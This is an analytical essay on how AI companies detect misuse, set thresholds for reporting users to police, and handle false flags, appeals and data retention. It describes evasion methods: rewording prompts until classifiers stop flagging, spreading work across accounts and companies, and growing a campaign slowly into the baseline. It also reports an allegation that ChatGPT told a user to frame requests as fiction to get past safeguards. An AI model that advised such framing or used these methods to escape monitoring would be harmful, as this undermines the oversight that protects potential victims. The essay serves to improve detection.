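OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that followed the same course. Investigators began with AI-generated social media posts and traced them to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Russia. The posts promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel. Its website ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere.

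OpenAI doesn't explain what drew its attention to the posts. It couldn't have measured the size of this campaign by counting flags, because the operators used ChatGPT mainly for short promotional posts and didn't use it to write the website's articles. Investigators had to look outside their own data, at the website, Telegram channels and social media accounts, to see what the posts were for.

No company reports that a rise in flags was the first signal in any of these cases. This is weak evidence against pooled alarms, because companies usually don't report what the first signal was, and Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and new. A campaign that a routine alarm caught in its first week might never appear in such a report.

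Some of the cases suggest what a company could count. A man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 prompts for images. He produced at least 1,500 headlines, or about 100 batches, which is three or four per account on average. A system that checked each account separately would have had little evidence, but one that grouped requests from all the accounts by format could have found about 100 nearly identical ones.

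A Chinese company's dating apps left even more evidence. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 people, most of whom presumably thought they were talking to humans. Anthropic reported that the instructions looked like ordinary role-play and that the fraud was not visible in any single exchange, so only the volume and repetition could have revealed it.

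### When misusers adapt

Unlike the bacteria that health departments track, people who misuse AI study how companies detect them. Russian hackers in Anthropic's report had AI agents test their malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer recognised it. Others could similarly reword their prompts until a classifier stopped flagging them. If many did so, the number of flags would fall while misuse grew.

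Banned users also return. The chikungunya platform regained access within days, and its developer changed it so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of secretly using Claude's answers to train its own models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fake accounts, Alibaba had a second pool ready.

Spreading work over many accounts defeats a limit on flags per account, but it doesn't lower the total number of flags. Rewording messages doesn't necessarily help either. Clio compares meanings, so it grouped several networks whose messages would have evaded a search for matching text. A pooled count is also harder to test against than a filter. Someone whose request is refused can reword it and try again, but nobody outside the company can see whether the day's count has set off an alarm.

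Spreading work over several companies avoids detection more effectively. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that misusers were increasingly combining different companies' models. Suppose four companies each have 1,000 false flags a day, and the campaign from the first example divides its 300 flags equally among them. Each company sees 75 extra flags, or 2.4 standard deviations, and none raises an alarm. If the companies combined their counts, the 300 extra flags would put the total 4.7 standard deviations above normal.

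Daily totals contain no names or messages, so sharing them would put users at far less risk than sharing conversations. Companies would have to agree on what to count, since one company's fraud flag may cover different conversations from another's. Anthropic and OpenAI already exchange information about particular campaigns, as the Kenyan case shows.

A patient operator can also expand a campaign slowly enough that it becomes part of the baseline. If a campaign adds five more flags each day than the day before, each day's count stays about 20 above the average of the previous seven days. The campaign reaches 300 flags a day after two months without coming near the threshold. Comparing each day with the same season last year, as England's health service does, would reveal the growth, but few AI services are similar enough from year to year for that to work.

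Marking clusters "to ignore" can also let misuse go undetected. The Kenyan operator produced political posts in batches of exactly 50 and used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops. If reviewers had told their software to ignore the advertising, it might have hidden the political posts as well.

### When the normal level moves

The number of flags can rise without any increase in misuse. If a product launch brings 30 percent more traffic, the screen in the first example will produce 300 extra flags, as many as the campaign did. News of a disease outbreak will bring harmless questions about viruses. A company can also cause a jump by changing its tests. Anthropic recently introduced new classifiers for explosives and weapons development, and flags on those subjects may well have risen the day it switched them on.

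Hospitals have similar problems, and Nobles and colleagues warn that even one nurse's repeated typing error can create a false cluster. But a chatbot's traffic might grow by a third in a month, and a hospital's patient numbers seldom grow that fast.

A company can correct for some of the variation in flag counts by dividing flags by total traffic, comparing Mondays with other Mondays, and running an old classifier alongside a new one until it knows how their counts differ. If these steps reduced the standard deviation from 150 to 60, the campaign of 300 flags would be visible again, at five standard deviations above normal.

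News is harder to correct for, because nobody knows in advance how many people will ask about it. Here a human reviewer has an advantage over a formula, and could often tell curiosity from a campaign by looking briefly at a sample. Thousands of people who are curious about an outbreak will word their questions differently and use accounts of different ages, while a campaign tends to repeat the same instructions from accounts created around the same time.

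During launches and elections, it makes more sense to keep the threshold where it is and have more staff available to check the alarms. Raising the threshold would avoid false alarms, but new kinds of misuse are most likely at these times, which is why Anthropic chose them for Clio.

### One person makes no cluster

Someone who plans an attack alone may have one revealing conversation, or ten. Ten extra flags would raise the daily count of 1,000 by only a third of a standard deviation, and no correction to the baseline would make them stand out. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Even the New York software needed nine people with the same unusual complaint to pick out the coffee drinkers.

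Pooling flags therefore can't replace reviewing individual ones where a single user could do great harm. If Anthropic had waited for a rise in flags about chikungunya, it might still not know about the platform, because the investigation began when a person decided to look into one blocked request.

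## What confirms a dangerous user, and when should the police be told?

No test can confirm that a chatbot user means to hurt someone. Reviewers must combine weaker evidence, such as the rest of the conversation and what the user wrote last month. The company must decide how sure it needs to be before calling the police. If it waits for signs of an imminent attack, it will miss people who are still months away from one, but if it reports every violent fantasy, it will mostly send the police to people who were never going to act.

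An attacker, an angry employee and someone testing the chatbot can all type the same threat, and a reviewer can't tell them apart by reading it more closely. BioWatch had a similar limit, since its laboratories could identify a bacterium but couldn't show that anyone had released it on purpose. Reviewers of child abuse images have an easier task, because they can usually confirm the abuse by looking at the picture.

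### What serves instead of a test

Reviewers can draw on four kinds of evidence. The times below are rough estimates.

| Evidence | What it can add | Time needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest of the conversation | Whether the user is writing a story, or has named a victim or a weapon | Minutes | An attacker can pretend to be writing a story |
| Behaviour over time | Whether the user keeps returning to the subject or is getting more specific | Days to months | The user may act before a pattern appears |
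| Links between accounts | Whether a banned user has come back, or several people are working together | Minutes to months | A careful user can hide the link |
| Outside information | Whether the person has a gun or has made threats elsewhere | Hours to weeks | Records may be incomplete, and the company can't see most of them |

AI companies don't publish error rates for any of these, but recent cases give some idea of their reliability.

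Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". According to The American Prospect, which quotes the Journal, Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several people involved in incidents the company reported to police. This suggests the process has some sensitivity but doesn't show its specificity, which depends on how many people on the list never did anything.

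Links between accounts work well against an influence campaign, which may leave dozens of accounts with the same habits, but less well against one person with two accounts. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed the second account of the person who carried out the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI found that account only after the shooter's name became public.

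Information from outside the user's conversations probably reveals the most about intent, because buying a weapon or visiting a target takes more commitment than typing about it. A company can search public posts, but the police can also look up gun records and talk to the user's family. A referral is therefore partly another confirmatory test that can supply the missing evidence, though unlike a second classifier, it may bring armed officers to the user's home.

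### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police, according to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

About a dozen employees discussed the case. Some took the messages as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI banned the account, but management decided not to report it because a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

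On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people. She shot five students and a teacher at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at the family home, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*. Police found her dead at the school, apparently from a self-inflicted injury. Reports agree on the number of deaths but differ on the number wounded. The Decoder reports at least 25, CBS News reports more than two dozen, and *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports 27.

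OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after it learned of the attack. It later gave them the second account as well.

In September, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to present her requests as fiction to get around its safeguards. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the Mother Jones article does not describe its sources. In December, lawyers suing OpenAI alleged in a court filing that she had acted out school shooting scenarios with ChatGPT dozens of times, and that the chatbot had helped her with 3D-printing a high-capacity magazine. No court has ruled on these claims. Whether reviewers could have seen those exchanges in June 2025 depends on when they took place and which account she used.

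If Mother Jones is right, the case also makes it less safe to clear a flag because the user says they are writing a novel. Reviewers clear many flags for that reason, and a would-be attacker can learn to give the same explanation.

For the first account, the screen and the human review both worked as designed. The classifier flagged a dangerous person among hundreds of millions of users, and the reviewers confirmed that she had broken the rules. A more sensitive classifier would have changed nothing at that point. The dispute is about the last threshold, between banning a user and calling the police. (The second account is another matter, since OpenAI's check for returning users failed there.)

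### The trouble with "imminent"

OpenAI's threshold for telling the police required the risk to be both credible and imminent, but the attack was eight months away. A reviewer who judged the danger correctly could still have decided that it was not imminent.

Timing is worth asking about because police can do more about an attack planned for Friday than about one that might happen next year, and because a person is more likely to drop a plan that is further off. But a distant threat also leaves more time to check, so a company could respond with a slower and gentler inquiry, for instance by asking a specialist police unit whether it already knows the person.

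Reviewers also used to look for a target, a means and a time. A rule that requires all three has low sensitivity even if each is fairly common. If each appeared in 60 percent of real attackers' conversations, independently of the others, all three would appear together in only 22 percent. The rule would miss an attacker who never told the chatbot the time, however much else the conversation revealed.

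Banning a user without referring them to the police protects the company's service, but it also means the company can no longer notice if the user's messages are getting more specific. If the user comes back under another name, the reviewers start again with no history.

### How OpenAI changed its rules

O'Leary's letter of 26 February 2026 described a looser policy. OpenAI had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, and no longer expected a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it referred them to the police. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

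OpenAI had begun this work "several months" earlier, so probably before the shooting, but it did not report the account until afterwards. This suggests that nobody had rechecked old bans against the new criteria, which would have taken little work compared with screening new traffic. When a company lowers its threshold for referral, it should reread the cases that fell just short of the old one.

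In April, OpenAI published the policy for all users. OpenAI kept "imminent and credible risk" as the standard but changed the evidence it accepts. Reviewers may now infer an imminent risk from a conversation that never mentions a date. That should raise sensitivity, but it leaves more to each reviewer's judgement, and two reviewers may infer different things from the same messages.

On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. That is slightly more than two a day, or about one for every six million weekly users. In the first half of the year it sent about 700 reports a day to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material, roughly 300 times as many. The gap has several causes, including a legal duty to report abuse images, but one is surely that reviewers can't confirm a plan the way they can confirm an image.

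Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the more than 200 referrals were justified. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not reveal how many led to arrests, which countries received them or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Without an earlier figure, outsiders also can't tell whether the looser criteria increased the number.

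OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as support. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom police accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

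Those dates put the arrest at about 20 June, before the third quarter began, so the case can't be one of the 200, though it may well be a good example of a referral. The company picked both stories itself, and Rijo doesn't describe either as ending in a conviction, so they are weak evidence about the other referrals.

OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) describes a man who repeatedly entered detailed plans to kill his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, and police arrested him. Few people would oppose a referral like this, because the man had named a victim and kept returning to the plan.

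The first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026, with a new edition every six months. OpenAI has promised relevant data but has not committed to publishing the outcomes of referrals. If it does publish them, the share reported as justified will depend on its definition of "justified". Yemen's disease surveillance system was able to report that 95 percent of its alerts were true because staff counted verified alerts rather than outbreaks. OpenAI could similarly count every referral that the police took seriously, every arrest, or only the cases in which police found preparations for an attack, and these counts would produce three very different percentages.

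OpenAI has also added steps short of telling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if that happens repeatedly, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Parents often know things a reviewer can't see, such as whether there is a gun in the house.

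### Anthropic's reports to the police

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account (Brinsa, 2026, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*). The man told The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, that he had been joking. By 4 September, police had not arrested or charged him.

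The delay of more than three days is hard to reconcile with an imminent threat. Anthropic hasn't explained it, and the time may have been spent waiting for a reviewer, investigating the user or deciding what to do. The report would have come too late for an attack planned for that weekend.

The second case went faster. At 5:10 a.m. on Saturday, 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next night, she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and by 30 September she faced a felony charge, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). She told investigators she used AI like a diary.

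The reviewers had a target and a weapon but no date, so a rule that required all three would have made them let the case go. Most people would probably want the police to check on someone who threatens a particular building and then reports getting a gun. Whether the police should have charged her is a separate question. The Florida law covers written threats of a mass shooting, so even a conviction would not establish that she planned to act on hers. Measuring the accuracy of referrals by counting arrests will therefore include some people who were never dangerous.

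Anthropic appears to have a lower threshold for reporting threats against its own staff. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) found at least nine police reports this year about threats to the company's employees and offices. Five concerned threats made in Claude conversations. Anthropic gave the police identifying information about those users, even when its security staff doubted the threats were credible.

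The company has some reason for caution. Days after the August messages, security guards stopped a man in its lobby who said that an executive would be killed. But a company that is both the possible victim and the reviewer has more to lose from a missed threat than from a false report. A reviewer with no connection to the target might decide differently.

Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure that is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property, even if the harm isn't imminent, but it doesn't establish when the company should tell the police. Brinsa objects that such policies describe what the company may do without revealing who decides, how fast or against what threshold.

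The police may also receive too little information to judge a case themselves. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic refused to show officers the messages and cited its internal policy, according to The American Prospect. In the Brazilian case, investigators allegedly had only half the conversation. Context is the best evidence reviewers have for telling a joke from a plan, so police who don't receive it must make the same judgment with weaker evidence.

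### Does the law require a report?

Soon after the shooting, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa, threatened legislation unless the company made changes, and reconvened an expert panel on online harms, according to The Logic. In response, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems. The government also said the Mother Jones article raised "serious questions" about the company (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

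Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, sets out seven categories of harm. The *Online Harms AI Audit*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, tested four chatbots on six of these categories, and the chatbots produced harmful content in full in 145 of 420 attempts. Rules on what a chatbot may produce could have mattered in Tumbler Ridge if the allegations about ChatGPT's answers are true, but they would not by themselves have determined whether OpenAI should report the user.

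In the United States, federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but Anthropic's reports of threats were voluntary. Van Dort calls the lack of a comparable framework for serious threats a "reporting gap" that the law should close. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It covers services that store content for their users, which may or may not include a particular chatbot.

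A legal duty to report would make companies more consistent, and a company could no longer keep quiet to avoid bad publicity. But if a company could be fined for missing an attacker and never for a false report, its safest policy would be to report almost everyone. Police already complain that they can't tell which of the many online reports of child abuse to investigate first. A duty that applied only after human review, and that protected companies whose reviewers had recorded a reasonable decision, would give them less reason to over-report.

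### How low should the threshold be?

People who want more referrals can point to other warnings that companies allegedly ignored. In a California lawsuit, a woman says that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. The next day, a human team reviewed the account, which named specific people and contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion." According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI neither warned those people nor suspended the man's access. If this is true, reviewers had the names of possible victims, so the case for acting was stronger than in Tumbler Ridge.

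Others fear that police will get more weak reports than they can handle and arrest people for things they only wrote. Many people type angry or frightening thoughts into a chatbot because they think nobody will read them. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, sees no reason to believe talking to murderer-themed chatbots generally leads to violence, and compares the worry to earlier fears about video games. The farmer in Brazil, who denies the accusation against him, spent 54 days in custody.

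Where the threshold is set matters a great deal. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts for violent content in one quarter, and five of them belong to people who will attack someone.

| Rule for telling the police | Future attackers reported (of 5) | Other people reported | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is credible, with target, means and timing stated | 1 | 49 | 2% |
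| Risk is credible, but details may be missing | 3 | 497 | 0.6% |
| Every account banned for violence | 5 | 9,995 | 0.05% |

Moving from the first rule to the second adds 450 reports and finds two more attackers, or 225 reports for each. Moving to the third adds another 9,500 reports and also finds two more, or 4,750 for each. If a police check costs $2,000, finding each extra attacker costs $450,000 in the first step and $9.5 million in the second.

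If one life is valued at $10 million, as it was for human review of flags, no longer requiring a stated target, means and time before reporting a user is worth the cost if the police have at least a 4.5 percent chance of preventing a death. Reporting everyone the company bans is worth the cost only if that chance is at least 95 percent, or if the attackers would kill many people. Neither figure includes the harm to people wrongly reported. On these numbers, the company should drop the requirement, as OpenAI did, but should not report everyone it bans.

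The real figures could be different. If 50 of the 10,000 were future attackers, wide reporting would look far more reasonable. OpenAI knows how many accounts it bans for violence and could publish that number, but nobody knows how many of those users will attack someone.

When to tell the police also depends on what they will do with the report. If they only check existing records, which takes little effort and embarrasses nobody, a fairly low threshold could be justified. An armed visit or an arrest needs much stronger evidence. Companies and police could agree on a separate kind of referral for each, so that a reviewer who is worried but unsure has an option other than staying silent or making an emergency call.

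### Counting the conversations that led to nothing

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how easy it was to predict, which psychologists call hindsight bias. When investigators reread a killer's messages after a shooting, every violent sentence looks like a warning, but they don't read the messages of people who wrote similar things and never attacked anyone.

In the invented example, all five attackers had written violent messages, but so had 9,995 people who harmed nobody. As a warning sign, such messages have a sensitivity of 100 percent but a positive predictive value of only one in 2,000. Anyone who reads only the attackers' messages will notice the high sensitivity and miss the low predictive value.

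O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account to the police shows only that the new criteria catch one case whose outcome is already known. To judge the criteria, we also need to know how many other accounts from June 2025 they would catch. If they would catch 20, the new rules look excellent, but 20,000 referrals would overwhelm the police.

To compare the old and new referral criteria, OpenAI could take all the accounts it banned for violence that month, remove the names, and have reviewers apply both sets of criteria without knowing which account is which. Some reviewers would probably recognise the Tumbler Ridge messages from the news, but the count of other referrals would still be informative.

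Hindsight can't explain everything about the case, though, because the employees who wanted to call the police said so in June 2025, when nobody knew what would happen. Their judgement therefore deserves more weight than conclusions reached after the shooting. How much more depends on how often the same employees had urged a referral for users who then did nothing. If they did so every week, they were bound to be right eventually, but if this was one of two or three cases in a year, management overruled a very good signal.

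Counting the harmless cases is difficult because a referral can change the outcome. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one or the person may never have been dangerous. Police could at least record whether they found a weapon, a written plan or other preparations on the first visit. These findings wouldn't prove what the person would have done, but companies could use them as something close to a confirmed result when checking their reviewers' decisions.

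## What does a false flag cost the user, and who may read the conversation?

A false flag may not affect the user at all, or it may lead to a stranger reading a private conversation, a closed account or a police visit. Health departments rarely cause such harm, because their analysts work with records that don't carry patients' names. An AI company usually knows which account sent a flagged message, and its staff may be able to open the conversation after a single flag.

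### How health departments avoid knowing who is ill

CDC's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2023) says that BioSense, the national platform, records the hospital, time, symptoms and medical notes for each emergency-room visit, along with the patient's sex, race, and month and year of birth. It doesn't record the patient's name, address or day of birth. Before sending a record, the state or local agency replaces the hospital's patient number with a code, so CDC can link several messages about one visit without learning who the patient was.

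Hospitals sometimes send too much information, so CDC scans the data every week for names, addresses and identifying numbers. It deletes any records that contain them and blocks the hospital until the problem is fixed. Another program removes telephone numbers from the chief complaint but leaves the symptoms. Local officials can see only their own area's records, unless another area has agreed to share.

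Officials who need to identify a patient must ask whoever holds the original record, as Maricopa County did when it contacted a hospital about a child with signs of spotted fever. Laws and contracts set further limits. CDC runs BioSense under the Public Health Service Act and later emergency preparedness laws. *The Impact of a Case of Ebola Virus Disease* reports that agreements with hospitals in north Texas allow the county to release only totals that identify nobody.

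The system collects a lot of data and protects patients mainly by keeping their names from the people who look for outbreaks. These protections have gaps. The Network for Public Health Law warns that data described as anonymous probably don't meet the definition in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and that someone might still identify a patient. *Distributed data processing for public health surveillance* adds that the risk is greatest when a code links one patient's visits over time. CDC also keeps the records indefinitely, and patients who object have to raise it with their hospital.

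### One flag opens a conversation

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) sets out rules for business use of the company's most capable models. By default, no employee can read a stored conversation. A flag from an automated system can allow a small group of approved reviewers to read it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Unlike CDC analysts, who work under similar access restrictions but start from a count, Anthropic's reviewers can start from what one person wrote.

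Under the same rules, Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after 30 days but may keep flagged ones longer. According to its privacy pages, it may keep a flagged chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. It can also use flagged conversations to improve its models even if the user has opted out of training, according to a copy of the privacy policy on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

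When misuse is rare, most flags are false, so most of the conversations kept longest may belong to people who did nothing wrong. The company could avoid much of this by deleting a flagged conversation soon after a reviewer clears it. Governments can also request anything the company keeps. OpenAI received 146 requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, plus 28 emergency requests.

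### What happens next, and how often

| What can follow a flag | How often it happens | Can a wrongly flagged user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger reads the conversation | Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to publish a count | No, and the user may never know |
| The chatbot withholds an answer | About one exchange in 2,000 for Anthropic's weapons filter | Often, by rewording the question or looking elsewhere |
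| The company closes the account | 11.4 million times at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, for all reasons | Sometimes, by appealing |
| The company tells the police | More than 200 times at OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 | No |

These counts include justified actions as well as mistakes. Users who lose an account notice at once and can complain, so appeals provide most of the public evidence on false positives. Users don't complain about someone reading their conversation if they don't know it happened.

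### How many bans are mistakes?

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and successful appeals rose 25-fold. The 2025 figures in the table come from a copy of Anthropic's data published by No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost AI accounts.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
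| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Anthropic gives no reason for the higher success rate. The company may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become more generous, or it may have banned a different mix of accounts.

The 42,000 overturned bans are only 0.4 percent of all bans in that half-year, but about 96 percent of banned users never appealed. If those users had been wrongly banned as often as the ones who did appeal, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. That is probably too high, because a spammer with hundreds of accounts has little reason to appeal. Anthropic could get a better estimate by rechecking a random thousand of the uncontested bans. If 20 of them proved wrong, the total would be about 260,000, including the 42,000 already overturned.

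Social media users in the European Union win appeals far more often. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30 percent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed under the Digital Services Act. Maynard compiled the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found reversals in 39.1 percent of complaints with a stated outcome, but warns that platforms count complaints differently. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin, ruled for users in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 decisions, according to RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body*.

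Users with a strong case are more likely to appeal, and only the most persistent go on to an outside body, so the three-quarters figure is not the error rate for all platform decisions. The gap between Anthropic's 10.6 percent and the platforms' 30 percent could mean that Anthropic bans more accurately or that it rejects more appeals that deserve to succeed. An outside body could find out which by rereading a sample of rejected appeals.

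### Meta's wrongful bans

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells a New York Times report on people who lost Facebook and Instagram accounts to automated moderation. Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English from Portugal, had nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta accused her of fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal in an automated reply and told her she could not ask for another review.

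Meta had said that month it would give AI more power to judge accounts and handle appeals. It later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. If the hackers posted the material, the flag identified the right account but wrongly implicated its owner. Palma and colleagues found the same confusion among reviewers of hijacked advertising accounts. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got her accounts back only after the Times intervened.

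Meta's spokesman said the new tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five of the accounts the Times asked about. But Meta gave no error rate for either the new tools or the staff, so readers can't tell how often the new tools make mistakes. If cheaper moderation led Meta to make 20 percent more decisions, the total number of mistakes would rise by about 4 percent, even with 13 percent fewer mistakes per decision.

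The comparison also leaves out appeals. An appeal is a confirmatory test, but it corrects few mistakes if the second judge reasons like the first. A person who can check identity documents or call the account's owner has evidence that the first test lacked.

### Who gets flagged by mistake?

People whose work or hobbies resemble misuse face more false flags, but few studies measure how many more. The clearest figures are for security work, where the probe Google DeepMind chose wrongly flagged 6.7 percent of harmless questions, compared with 0.7 percent of ordinary coding prompts. If its errors were independent, someone who asked ten such security questions in a day would have about a 50 percent chance of at least one false flag, compared with about 7 percent for a programmer who sent ten ordinary prompts. The researchers chose the security questions because they resembled attacks, so a typical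 security engineer would probably see fewer false flags.

Repeated false flags are dangerous to a user if the company counts them. OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024 described an automated system that tracked each account's violations, sent warnings and could close the account after repeated misuse. A trained person had usually confirmed the violations that could lead to closure. For a security engineer, human review is therefore a protection as well as an intrusion, because a reviewer can clear false flags that could otherwise look like a pattern of misuse and do lasting damage.

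For other groups the evidence is thinner:

- **Researchers.** Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than its text classifiers did.
- **Writers and players of games.** Clio revealed that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of fantasy creatures, though Anthropic gave no rate.
- **People in distress.** The automated judge in the Ash study wrongly marked five of 594 conversations, or 0.8 percent. Everyone in the study was using a mental health chatbot, so there is no other group to compare them with.
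- **Speakers of other languages and dialects.** OpenAI acknowledged that its moderation model had limited support for languages other than English until September 2024. Its replacement did better in 98 percent of the languages tested. OpenAI's measure combined missed cases with false flags, and the report gives no figures for dialects.

Companies could show how large these differences are by publishing separate rates for harmless text from each group, as Google DeepMind's researchers did for security questions.

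### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms challenge decisions to remove their content or suspend their accounts, and it requires companies to report on their use of automated moderation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* refers to Article 20, which covers complaints to the company, and Article 21, which covers disputes before an outside body. Under Article 20, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and a platform may not make them by automated means alone. If no person supervised Meta's rejection of Hanson's appeal, the rejection would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

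It is less clear how much of this applies to chatbots, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, and most chatbot conversations are private. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that the company considers within the Act's scope. Appeals Centre Europe's first report covered six social media services and no chatbots.

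On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the Digital Services Act's strictest tier as a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the duties that now apply to ChatGPT's search function: risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits, access to data and public reporting. It does not list a right to appeal a ban over a private conversation.

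The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Losing a business account might qualify, but having one answer blocked almost certainly would not.

The United States has no general federal law that gives a banned chatbot user a right to human review or an appeal, so American users' appeals depend mostly on company policy. OpenAI stated in its 2024 report that people review appeals against account closures, but its general policy page says only that OpenAI "may reassess" a decision. The constitutional limits on searches apply to the government and not to private companies, which can monitor conversations under their own terms of service.

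### Accounts that nobody can review later

Many business customers can avoid human review. By default, OpenAI logs what developers and businesses send to its models and keeps the logs for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Approved customers can choose "zero data retention", under which OpenAI doesn't store their prompts or the answers. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but a reviewer can't go back later to read the context.

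Automated tests also lose sensitivity without stored data, because some attacks only show up across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. For this reason, Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026 and began keeping business conversations for 30 days.

Customers objected to the data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models and that banks, hospitals and law firms could not adopt them. In less than three months Anthropic announced a different arrangement, and by 23 November enterprise customers could keep prompts and answers on their own servers, as Bonifacic reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026).

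Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the new system, in which software looks for patterns across a period of stored traffic and sends its flags to the customer. The customer's own staff then read the conversations and, unlike a reviewer at Anthropic, can ask the employee what the request was for. But a customer that is itself misusing the model would receive its own flags. A front company that resold access to weapons researchers would be unlikely to report itself, so the system depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic chooses which customers are eligible.

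OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which the company learns only the category and severity of an alert and can act against the customer on that basis. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the conversation, so a wrongly accused law firm may have to reveal a client's secrets to clear itself.

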